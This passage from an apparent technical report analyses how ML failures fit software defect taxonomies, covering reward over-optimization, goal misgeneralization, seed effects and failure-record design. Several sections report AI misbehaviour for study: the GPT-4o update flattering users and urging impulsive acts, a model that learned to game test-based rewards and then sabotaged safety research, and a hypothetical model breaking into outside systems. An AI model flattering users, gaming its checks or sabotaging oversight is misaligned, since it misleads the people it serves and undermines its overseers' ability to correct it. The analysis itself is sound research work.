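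For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d defined as the square root of KL, the following formulas fit the gold score R well:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. When d is small, the α term dominates and quality improves as d increases. At larger d, the β term dominates and quality falls. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

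With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would give these results:

| Answers generated (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, because the best score can only improve when there are more answers to choose from. Someone who saw only that score would keep adding answers past 150.

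Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The main limitation is that the gold scores come from another learned model, so the results may differ when a proxy replaces human judges.

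Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true score rises by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of proxy score. With equal variances, that is half a point. The gains are disappointing, but they never turn into losses. For quality to fall, the proxy's mistakes must favour the answers that optimisation selects. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm at all, since it still ranks them correctly. It also summarises work on other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline, so a flawed proxy doesn't always produce a peak.

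Later studies found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined three methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, and found that quality rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. But with one of the methods, the largest model showed little or no decline.

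In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as a judge to score each answer against a rubric, or checklist. They checked the results on a separate test with a stronger judge from another company. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that varied with the answers' style might.

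One remedy was to leave out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so the model could not rely on satisfying any one item. Omitting about half the items reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback also slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

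Accuracy can begin to fall almost as soon as training starts. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45, while the training reward improved. After the full run, the model gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

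More preference data allows more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model, an upper limit on the gain in true reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the limit is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

If K is less than log M, a developer can still gain by optimising further. Beyond log M, the data contain too little information to support more improvement. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 40 percent. The formula fitted the experiments with language models very well (R² of 0.99 in the main test), but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form.

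### Whether these are requirements defects

Three of the four kinds have a plausible place in the classic schemes.

| Objective failure | ODC defect type | IEEE type and mode | IEEE insertion activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | Assignment or algorithm, incorrect | Logic, wrong | Coding |
| Wrong choice of loss | Algorithm, incorrect | Logic, wrong | Design |
| Flawed proxy | Function, incorrect | Other, wrong | Requirements or design |
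| Over-optimization | Assignment if the team stops training earlier; function if it replaces the reward | Unclear | Unclear |

A defender of the existing schemes could go further and argue that everything below the first row is a requirements defect. IEEE's examples for the insertion activity "Requirements" include an incorrectly specified function and a function that customers need but the specification omits. Hollander (2025), who works on testing autonomous vehicles, defines a "spec bug" as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want", and does not limit the term to learned models. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) connects reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, with the incomplete specifications that software engineers have struggled with for decades.

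Recording "Requirements" as the insertion activity is correct when the written requirement is itself wrong. But suppose a help desk's requirement says that replies must solve the user's problem, and a developer rewards thumbs-up ratings. The requirement is fine, but the reward implements it poorly. If the record still says "Requirements", a manager will review a document that needs no changes. The reward is a requirement for the training process and an implementation for the people who wanted the model, so one field can't show which of the two went wrong.

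Another difference is that programmers often notice a bad requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes a program that is supposed to store clients' data but never stores the values they supply. Its requirements did not explicitly rule this out, but a human expert would probably reject the program whatever its benchmark score. Training has no such expert unless someone adds one. This is a good reason to rate omissions in a reward as more severe, but not to create a new category.

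The main gap in both schemes is over-optimization. In the medical experiment, training with the same checklists and judge improved the model up to step 240 and made it worse afterwards. The number of steps could accurately be called a wrong setting, but nobody could have known the right number without the stronger judge. A record of such a failure therefore has to state how far training had gone and which independent measure revealed the decline, and neither scheme has a field for either one.

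IEEE's definitions can also delay the record of a problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends declaring an incident when a proxy score rises but tracks real quality less closely, even if the system still meets its acceptance threshold. Under IEEE's definitions, no failure has happened yet, so a team could open a defect record only if it had a requirement that the reward track quality.

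### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was far more detailed. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

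The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

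An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering reply 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The flattering reply scores lower until w, the weight on signals of this kind, reaches one third. Three changes that each shift 15 percent of the total weight to these signals would all pass when tested alone. Together, they raise w to 0.45, and the flattering reply then scores higher.

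OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The users' approval was weaker evidence than it appeared, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added to the reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

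The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

| Field | Possible entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ODC trigger | Ordinary conversation | Memory made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI named no specific condition |
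| ODC defect type | Interface for the new prompt; build/package/merge for the rollback | Neither describes the reward |
| IEEE configuration | GPT-4o with the April update | None |
| IEEE test reference | Blank | No test had failed |
| IEEE artifact | Blank, or "combined reward" | OpenAI suspected several changes acting together |
| IEEE type | Other | The sample values include none for a reward |
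| IEEE insertion activity | Design | The sample values do not include training |
| IEEE probability | Blank | OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic answers |

"Requirements" would be the wrong insertion activity here because OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. However, the combined reward did not enforce this requirement, and no deployment test checked it. The most likely diagnosis, in the terms of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, is misweighting, but this is unconfirmed because OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

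### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. A single mention is harmless, so no individual answer was a failure, and the change was visible only in how often the word appeared.

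The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of its responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

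This supports an entry that the GPT-4o record lacks. An engineer could list the Nerdy reward under IEEE's "artifact" and record its mode as "wrong". The evidence is still mainly a correlation between the reward and the words, because OpenAI does not describe a second training run that differed only in the reward. But the audit examined the suspected reward directly, and the habit was strongest where that reward applied.

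Mentions of creatures also rose in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, and suggests a loop in which rewarded answers became training data for later models. If so, the fault in the objective produced a fault in the data. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such chains, but an IEEE failure record can list only one defect as the cause.

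OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. The ODC type would depend on the remedy, as with the help desk's seven remedies. Someone classifying the failure by the added instruction alone would have recorded an interface defect and missed the reward as the cause.

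### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

A model can also earn reward by cheating on the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from a learning environment with loopholes, although the boundary is fuzzy. Developers repair a flawed reward by changing what earns it, and they close loopholes by fixing bugs or enforcing rules. A programming task whose reward depends on passing tests has a loophole if the model can make the tests report success without solving the problem. This defect fits the ODC type "checking, missing" because the grading program failed to verify something, and the fix may take a few lines of code.

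A November 2025 Anthropic study suggests that such a record could badly understate the harm. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. This resembles the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code, but here it came from learning to exploit a reward. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose vulnerable tasks, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

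In the same study, when the training instructions permitted exploiting the tests, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The loopholes and the reward were the same in both cases, so the faulty grading program can't fully explain the wider failures. An engineer could classify the missing check correctly under ODC and repair it for future training, but the model already trained without that check would continue to misbehave elsewhere.

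## Failures of generalization with sound code, data and objective

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples set aside from the same source as the training data. A model can do well on these and still fail on inputs from elsewhere. Such a failure is a generalization failure if an investigator has checked the code, training data and objective and found nothing wrong.

This definition works by exclusion, so further investigation can show that a case doesn't belong in the category. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The paper suggests that the model saw few harmful requests in training, so an informative answer had nearly always been the right one. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness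 first and may have preferred informative answers even to harmful requests, in which case the failure came from the objective. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for harmful requests had been noisy, and the paper leaves the question open.

### Four overlapping terms

Researchers use four terms for these failures. One is distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use differ from those in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs but only 25.9 percent on ObjectNet, a collection that shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

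In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that works in training but is not the one its developers intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If the model examines patients before a doctor does, there will be no marks. An investigator could also call this a data failure, since the correlation between the marks and cancer is real but misleading, as with the survival of the asthma patients.

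A pipeline is underspecified if it can return several models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights of the last training stage. They compared two of them in detail and found that the two models' probabilities were about equally reliable on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly differed in reliability on images from a fifth type.

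In goal misgeneralization, the model stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The CoinRun failure fits all four terms. The coin's position changed between training and testing (distribution shift), running right was enough to succeed in training (shortcut learning), the training levels were consistent with more than one goal (underspecification), and the agent competently pursued the wrong one (goal misgeneralization). ODC defect types must be mutually exclusive, so these terms can't serve as defect types.

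### Models that a held-out test cannot tell apart

Let P be the distribution that both the training examples and the held-out examples come from. The risk of a model f is its average loss ℓ on examples from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The architecture allows a set of possible models, F. Within it, D'Amour and colleagues are interested in the models whose risk is close to the lowest achievable, which one can write as

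F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where ε is a difference in risk too small to matter. Underspecification causes trouble when the models in F* behave differently on inputs that P rarely or never produces. The pipeline returns one of them, and a held-out test cannot show which kind it has returned. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a similar set, the Rashomon set, as all models whose test error is within ε of a satisfactory reference model. It notes that the right ε depends on the application, so how many models count as equally good is partly a matter of judgment.

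Suppose that "fire" and "alarm" always occur together in the help desk's old messages, and that together they should add 3 to the word-counting model's sum. Their weights could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 each. All three versions give identical answers on every held-out message, because those messages also contain both words or neither. If a new message says "fire in the kitchen", and the other words and the constant add up to −2, the three versions produce sums of 1, −2 and −0.5.

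| Weight of "fire" | Weight of "alarm" | Sum | P(urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |

Only the first version sends the message to the urgent queue. Training would produce something close to the equal split with any random seed, because the two weights start near zero and every training step changes them by the same amount. Such a tendency, which comes from the architecture or training method and not from the data, is an inductive bias. Underspecified data can therefore lead to the same failure in every run or to behaviour that varies between runs.

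D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of the same problem in medical genetics. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually keep only one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The models performed about equally well on held-out British patients. Their performance varied far more on patients outside that group, and a model's rank on the British patients correlated only weakly with its rank on the others (0.135).

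### A hundred runs of BERT

In the best-known seed experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and used the same training data. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

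All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out examples, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the labels. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models used a particular shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

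The range is too wide to be an accident of the test. But even the best run did only modestly better than guessing, so all hundred of McCoy and colleagues' models failed, to different degrees. The differences were also concentrated in one of the test's six main categories.

The models also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the same 100 models into those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words. The weights of the two groups lay in separate loss basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

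Comparing the 50 image classifiers separates the effect of the seed from the rest of the failure. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.11 percentage points on held-out ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, more than twenty times as much. But average accuracy on the pixelated images was 56 points lower, at 19.7 percent. All 50 models shared most of that failure, so the seed explains only a small part of it.

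Some apparent seed effects come from using a limited set of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

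### Seed effects in newer language models

BERT is small and old by current standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the seed has little effect on newer language models' average scores but can strongly affect individual answers and some abilities.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) repeated the training of two large models three times each and found that validation loss differed by less than 0.07 percent between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first round of training on artificial text helps, using three seeds for a model with 3 billion weights. The model's average score on a set of standard tests stayed between 54.0 and 54.5. The gain on those tests was almost the same for every seed, but the estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have led to the conclusion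 that the artificial text helps with grammar or that it doesn't.

Language models with the same average score can answer different questions correctly, like the image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, except for two runs of the largest model that had visibly gone wrong during training. Yet Cohen's kappa between the answers of different runs was only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, as it was for the two engineers who sorted defects into "function" and "other".

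Differences between models trained with different random seeds may shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models became more alike again late in training, whereas smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, which is a concern for anyone who depends on a model in rare situations.

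For some abilities, training runs divide into those that acquire the ability and those that don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of two Qwen models with random weights, then trained them on news text mixed with questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They ran each set-up with 80 seeds. A score near 0 means a model produced no valid answers, and guessing gives 25 percent.

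| Weights in the model | Share of MMLU in training | Scores over 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Zhao and colleagues reset only part of each model because repeating the full training would have cost too much, so results may vary less between ordinary training runs. They saw the same split in small models trained from scratch to add numbers. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and at many model sizes some seeds produced a model that could add 40-digit numbers while others did not.

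Fine-tuning results can split in this way too. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, where the seed also determined which examples it received. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those scored at chance. Almost no run scored near the average.

The random seed can also affect whether a flaw in the data leads to a failure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. Only two became misaligned consistently across seeds.

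### What the CoinRun agent learned

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward exactly matched the researchers' goal. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. The obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end.

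Once Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They then made the wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going.

To distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary incompetence, they compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it is following a fixed table of reactions. If the agent earns little reward and

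p(τ | pursuing a goal) > p(τ | fixed reactions)

holds on average, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world with paths built for the purpose, the method gave a probability of 99.99 percent that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 6.7 percent for one that wandered. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers language models. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal better. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

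Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test, and a higher percentage helped further. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with another learning algorithm corrected its goal while practising on the altered levels, although it received no reward there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaced the usual aim of maximising average reward with minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best possible result. It proved, in a formal model, that approximately achieving the usual aim allows goal misgeneralization, while approximately achieving the new one does not. In its grid-world experiments, methods based on the new aim were more robust, although they did not always achieve that aim.

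CoinRun differs from the BERT experiment in that Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several random seeds, so the failure was not due to chance in a single run.

### The argument that there is no fault

Suppose the help desk trains its model twice, with seeds 1 and 2. Both models pass the held-out test, but in use the first recognises reports of smoke and the second does not. Both runs used the same data, objective, architecture, settings and training code. Any fault in these would have been present in both runs, so it could not by itself explain why only the second model misses the reports.

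That leaves the seed, which is an arbitrary number. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds over a range of language tasks and found that none was consistently better, despite a common belief that 42 is. Changes much smaller than a new seed can also affect the trained model. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed all other randomness from training, slightly changed one weight near the start in one of two identical copies of a model, and found that the copies ended up with clearly different weights. If seed 2 counts as the fault, then perhaps the starting value of any weight does too, if changing it would have led to a better model.

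ODC can still classify this failure. The fix is to change the seed from 2 to 1 in the settings file, which makes it an assignment defect, the same type as the wrong colour constant. This classification would be formally correct, but it would not help prevent the next failure, because seed 1 may be the one that fails after next month's retraining on new messages. IEEE's scheme allows a failure with no linked fault, but that option is meant for cases where nobody found the cause. Here the engineers can list everything that went into both runs, and none of it is deficient.

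This argument is weaker than it seems. Mandelbugs in ordinary programs also cause failures in some runs and not in others. If two parts of a program sometimes write to the same memory at once, the program may crash in one run out of five, but the four successful runs don't show that the code is sound. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the code contains a dormant fault that a particular order of events activates. One could likewise treat the seed as the trigger and look for the fault in the shared pipeline.

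Programmers can blame the code in that case because they expect a program to work whatever the order of events. The help desk could set a similar requirement for its pipeline, for example that at least 95 percent of seeds produce a model that passes. A pipeline that fails with one seed in five would break this requirement, even if the latest model is good. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* similarly evaluates the recipe and not just one model it produces. But the programmer can also point to the missing lock that let the two parts of the program interfere, while the help desk knows only that its pipeline as a whole is defective and still has to find out what to change.

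### Missing coverage as the fault

An obvious reply is that the training data lacked the right examples. CoinRun supports this well, since moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels largely fixed the problem. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also support it, since raising the share of relevant questions took the smaller model from almost no successful runs to success with every seed. On this view, a fault only has to make failure more likely, so the gap in the data can be a fault even though the successful run used the same data.

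After a model fails on any new kind of input, anyone can say that the data contained too few examples like it, but that just restates the failure. The 100,000 CoinRun levels were varied by ordinary standards, and the researchers knew which variation was missing because they had designed the test around it. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty that developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity.

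Sometimes the training data contained enough information to distinguish the intended goal from the one the model learned. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples in training and never for shields, but favoring shields worked well in short games, so training did little to discourage it. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem.

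In other cases the missing data cannot exist yet. D'Amour and colleagues use the example of forecasting an epidemic from its early weeks. The early growth rate is β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. With invented values, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 a day, so the early counts fit both pairs equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 6 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 30 percent. The early counts aren't defective just because they lack later cases. A better remedy is to measure D by studying patients.

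Missing coverage counts as a cause if someone adds the missing examples, retrains with many seeds and sees fewer failures. Suppose 4 of the help desk's 20 runs miss reports of smoke, and none of 20 runs with added reports does. If the additions made no difference, all four failures would still fall in the first group about 5 percent of the time. With 8 failures in 40 runs against none in 40, the figure is 0.3 percent. Eighty runs are practical for a word-counting program but not for a large language model. Even with that many runs, coverage would not be the only possible cause. Zhao and colleagues got the same improvement from a larger model with no change in the data mixture, so the fault could equally be the smaller model's size.

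### Incomplete requirements as the fault

A held-out test measures only a model's average performance on data like its training data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating further requirements explicitly and testing each one. If the help desk never wrote that the model must recognise a fire report without the word "alarm", the omission can be classed as a specification fault under the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues.

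A model's behavior counts as a failure of generalization only if someone has decided what the model should do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

More often the requirement was clear. In CoinRun it was the reward itself. Shah and colleagues also instructed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, to give the answer to a sum once all the values were known. They gave it ten example conversations in which it had to ask for two unknown values first. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was instead of giving the answer.

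A written requirement has no effect on a model's weights until someone turns it into training data, an objective or a test. A missing requirement can explain why a team didn't try to prevent a failure or look for it, but not why seed 1 produced a model that recognised smoke and seed 2 did not, because both runs had the same requirements. A team can also always add a clause afterwards that forbids whatever went wrong, so calling the requirement incomplete may add nothing to the failure report.

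### The test as the fault

The help desk could also blame the test. Forty reports of smoke among the test messages would probably have exposed the second model, and the team would have released the first. Unlike the other two replies, this one accounts for the difference between the seeds as far as users are concerned. A test plan is a work product, so IEEE's scheme can record the gap as a defect with an artifact and a correction.

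The gap in testing led to the second model's release, but the model would have misjudged reports of smoke with or without a test. When an inspector overlooks a wrong colour constant, engineers still locate the fault in the constant and treat the inspection as a separate problem. The second model has no such constant, so it is tempting to treat the missing test as the cause of the failure rather than the reason nobody noticed it.

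A better test also helps only if some run can pass it. In CoinRun, the agent from every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried would have failed, and in the BERT experiment even the best of 100 models did barely better than guessing on the swapped sentences. Choosing among runs can also be useless because an advantage on one set of examples may not carry over to another. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, the 15 percent of smaller BERT models that did best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on another.

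Comparing several runs can at least show where a test covers too little, without anyone labelling new examples. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on 16 percent of the held-out ImageNet photographs and on 51 percent of those in ObjectNet. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good models agreed more on the cases they were more likely to get right. The help desk could send a person any message on which its models disagree, but it would still miss the failures that all its models share. All 100 BERT models, for example, mislabelled the same 526 held-out examples, although the dataset's own labels for some of these were probably wrong.

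## What a usable hybrid scheme requires

A hybrid scheme, one that covers both code defects and failures of learned behaviour, would have to record several suspected causes with the evidence for each, and any remedies that somebody tried and dropped, without making ordinary bugs much slower to record. IEEE's failure record can describe what happened, and ODC has a type for any code that someone changes, but neither has room for this additional information. The help desk's second model, for example, misses reports of smoke, and whoever retrains it next month will want to know what the team learned from the failure.

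### What the record should contain

A hybrid scheme should record the description of a failure separately from its cause, as IEEE's scheme does, because an engineer who must name a cause before saving the record will sometimes have to guess. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model was misaligned, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The description should name the missed requirement and the model version. If the requirement is a rate, it should also give the sample and the period.

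The record should allow for no cause, one cause or several. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component seems to have failed.

An engineer can decide whether two causes need separate entries by using a test from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which treats two failure modes as different if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. The paper's instructions also call for reporting the concrete defect and, in general, not the failure to detect it. Similarly, when an inspector overlooks a wrong colour constant, engineers record the constant as the defect rather than the oversight.

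Each cause also needs its evidence and a confidence. The instructions reserve 0.9 and above for failures with direct confirmation, such as a user's correction or a tool's output, and put anything that rests mainly on the investigator's inference below 0.7. Being sure that something contributed is different from knowing how much it contributed, which an experiment can sometimes measure:

effect of a cause = failure rate with the cause present − failure rate with it removed

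Suppose a model breaks into outside systems in 40 percent of tests when the network is open and the prompt sets no limits, and never otherwise. Either closing the network or setting limits lowers the failure rate by all 40 percentage points. The two effects add up to 80 points, twice the failure rate, so it makes no sense to divide the failures between the two causes.

The engineer should also record which part of the system each cause lies in. Most of the values to choose from are parts of the training pipeline. Others are needed to cover a working system's requirements, surrounding code, operating environment and use, and the engineer must be able to enter "unknown". If the cause is in code, the engineer also records its ODC type. For other causes, an ODC type would mostly reflect the remedy the team happened to choose, as with the seven remedies for the smoke message.

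A hybrid scheme needs to record each remedy separately, along with its effect on the failure, its cost and any correct answers it broke. Vallespir and colleagues found that ODC can mark a defect introduced by an earlier fix, but that none of the six schemes they compared recorded the cost of a correction. That omission is more serious when a repair may mean retraining a large model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. To answer that, investigators need a measured result for each remedy, not just a list of what the developer did.

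Diagnoses also change. The 1993 edition of IEEE's standard had separate fields for the suspected and the actual cause. A hybrid record could keep every dated version of the diagnosis so that readers can see why it changed. Pan and colleagues add that evidence about a system may become invalid when its model, prompt or tools change. A closed record should therefore name the system version it applies to, and a team that updates the model should repeat the relevant tests.

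### Existing schemes

The scheme closest to these requirements is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI systems. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Annotators read public reports of an incident and label what the system was for, how it worked and what technical causes contributed to the failure. They mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in a report and explain their reasoning.

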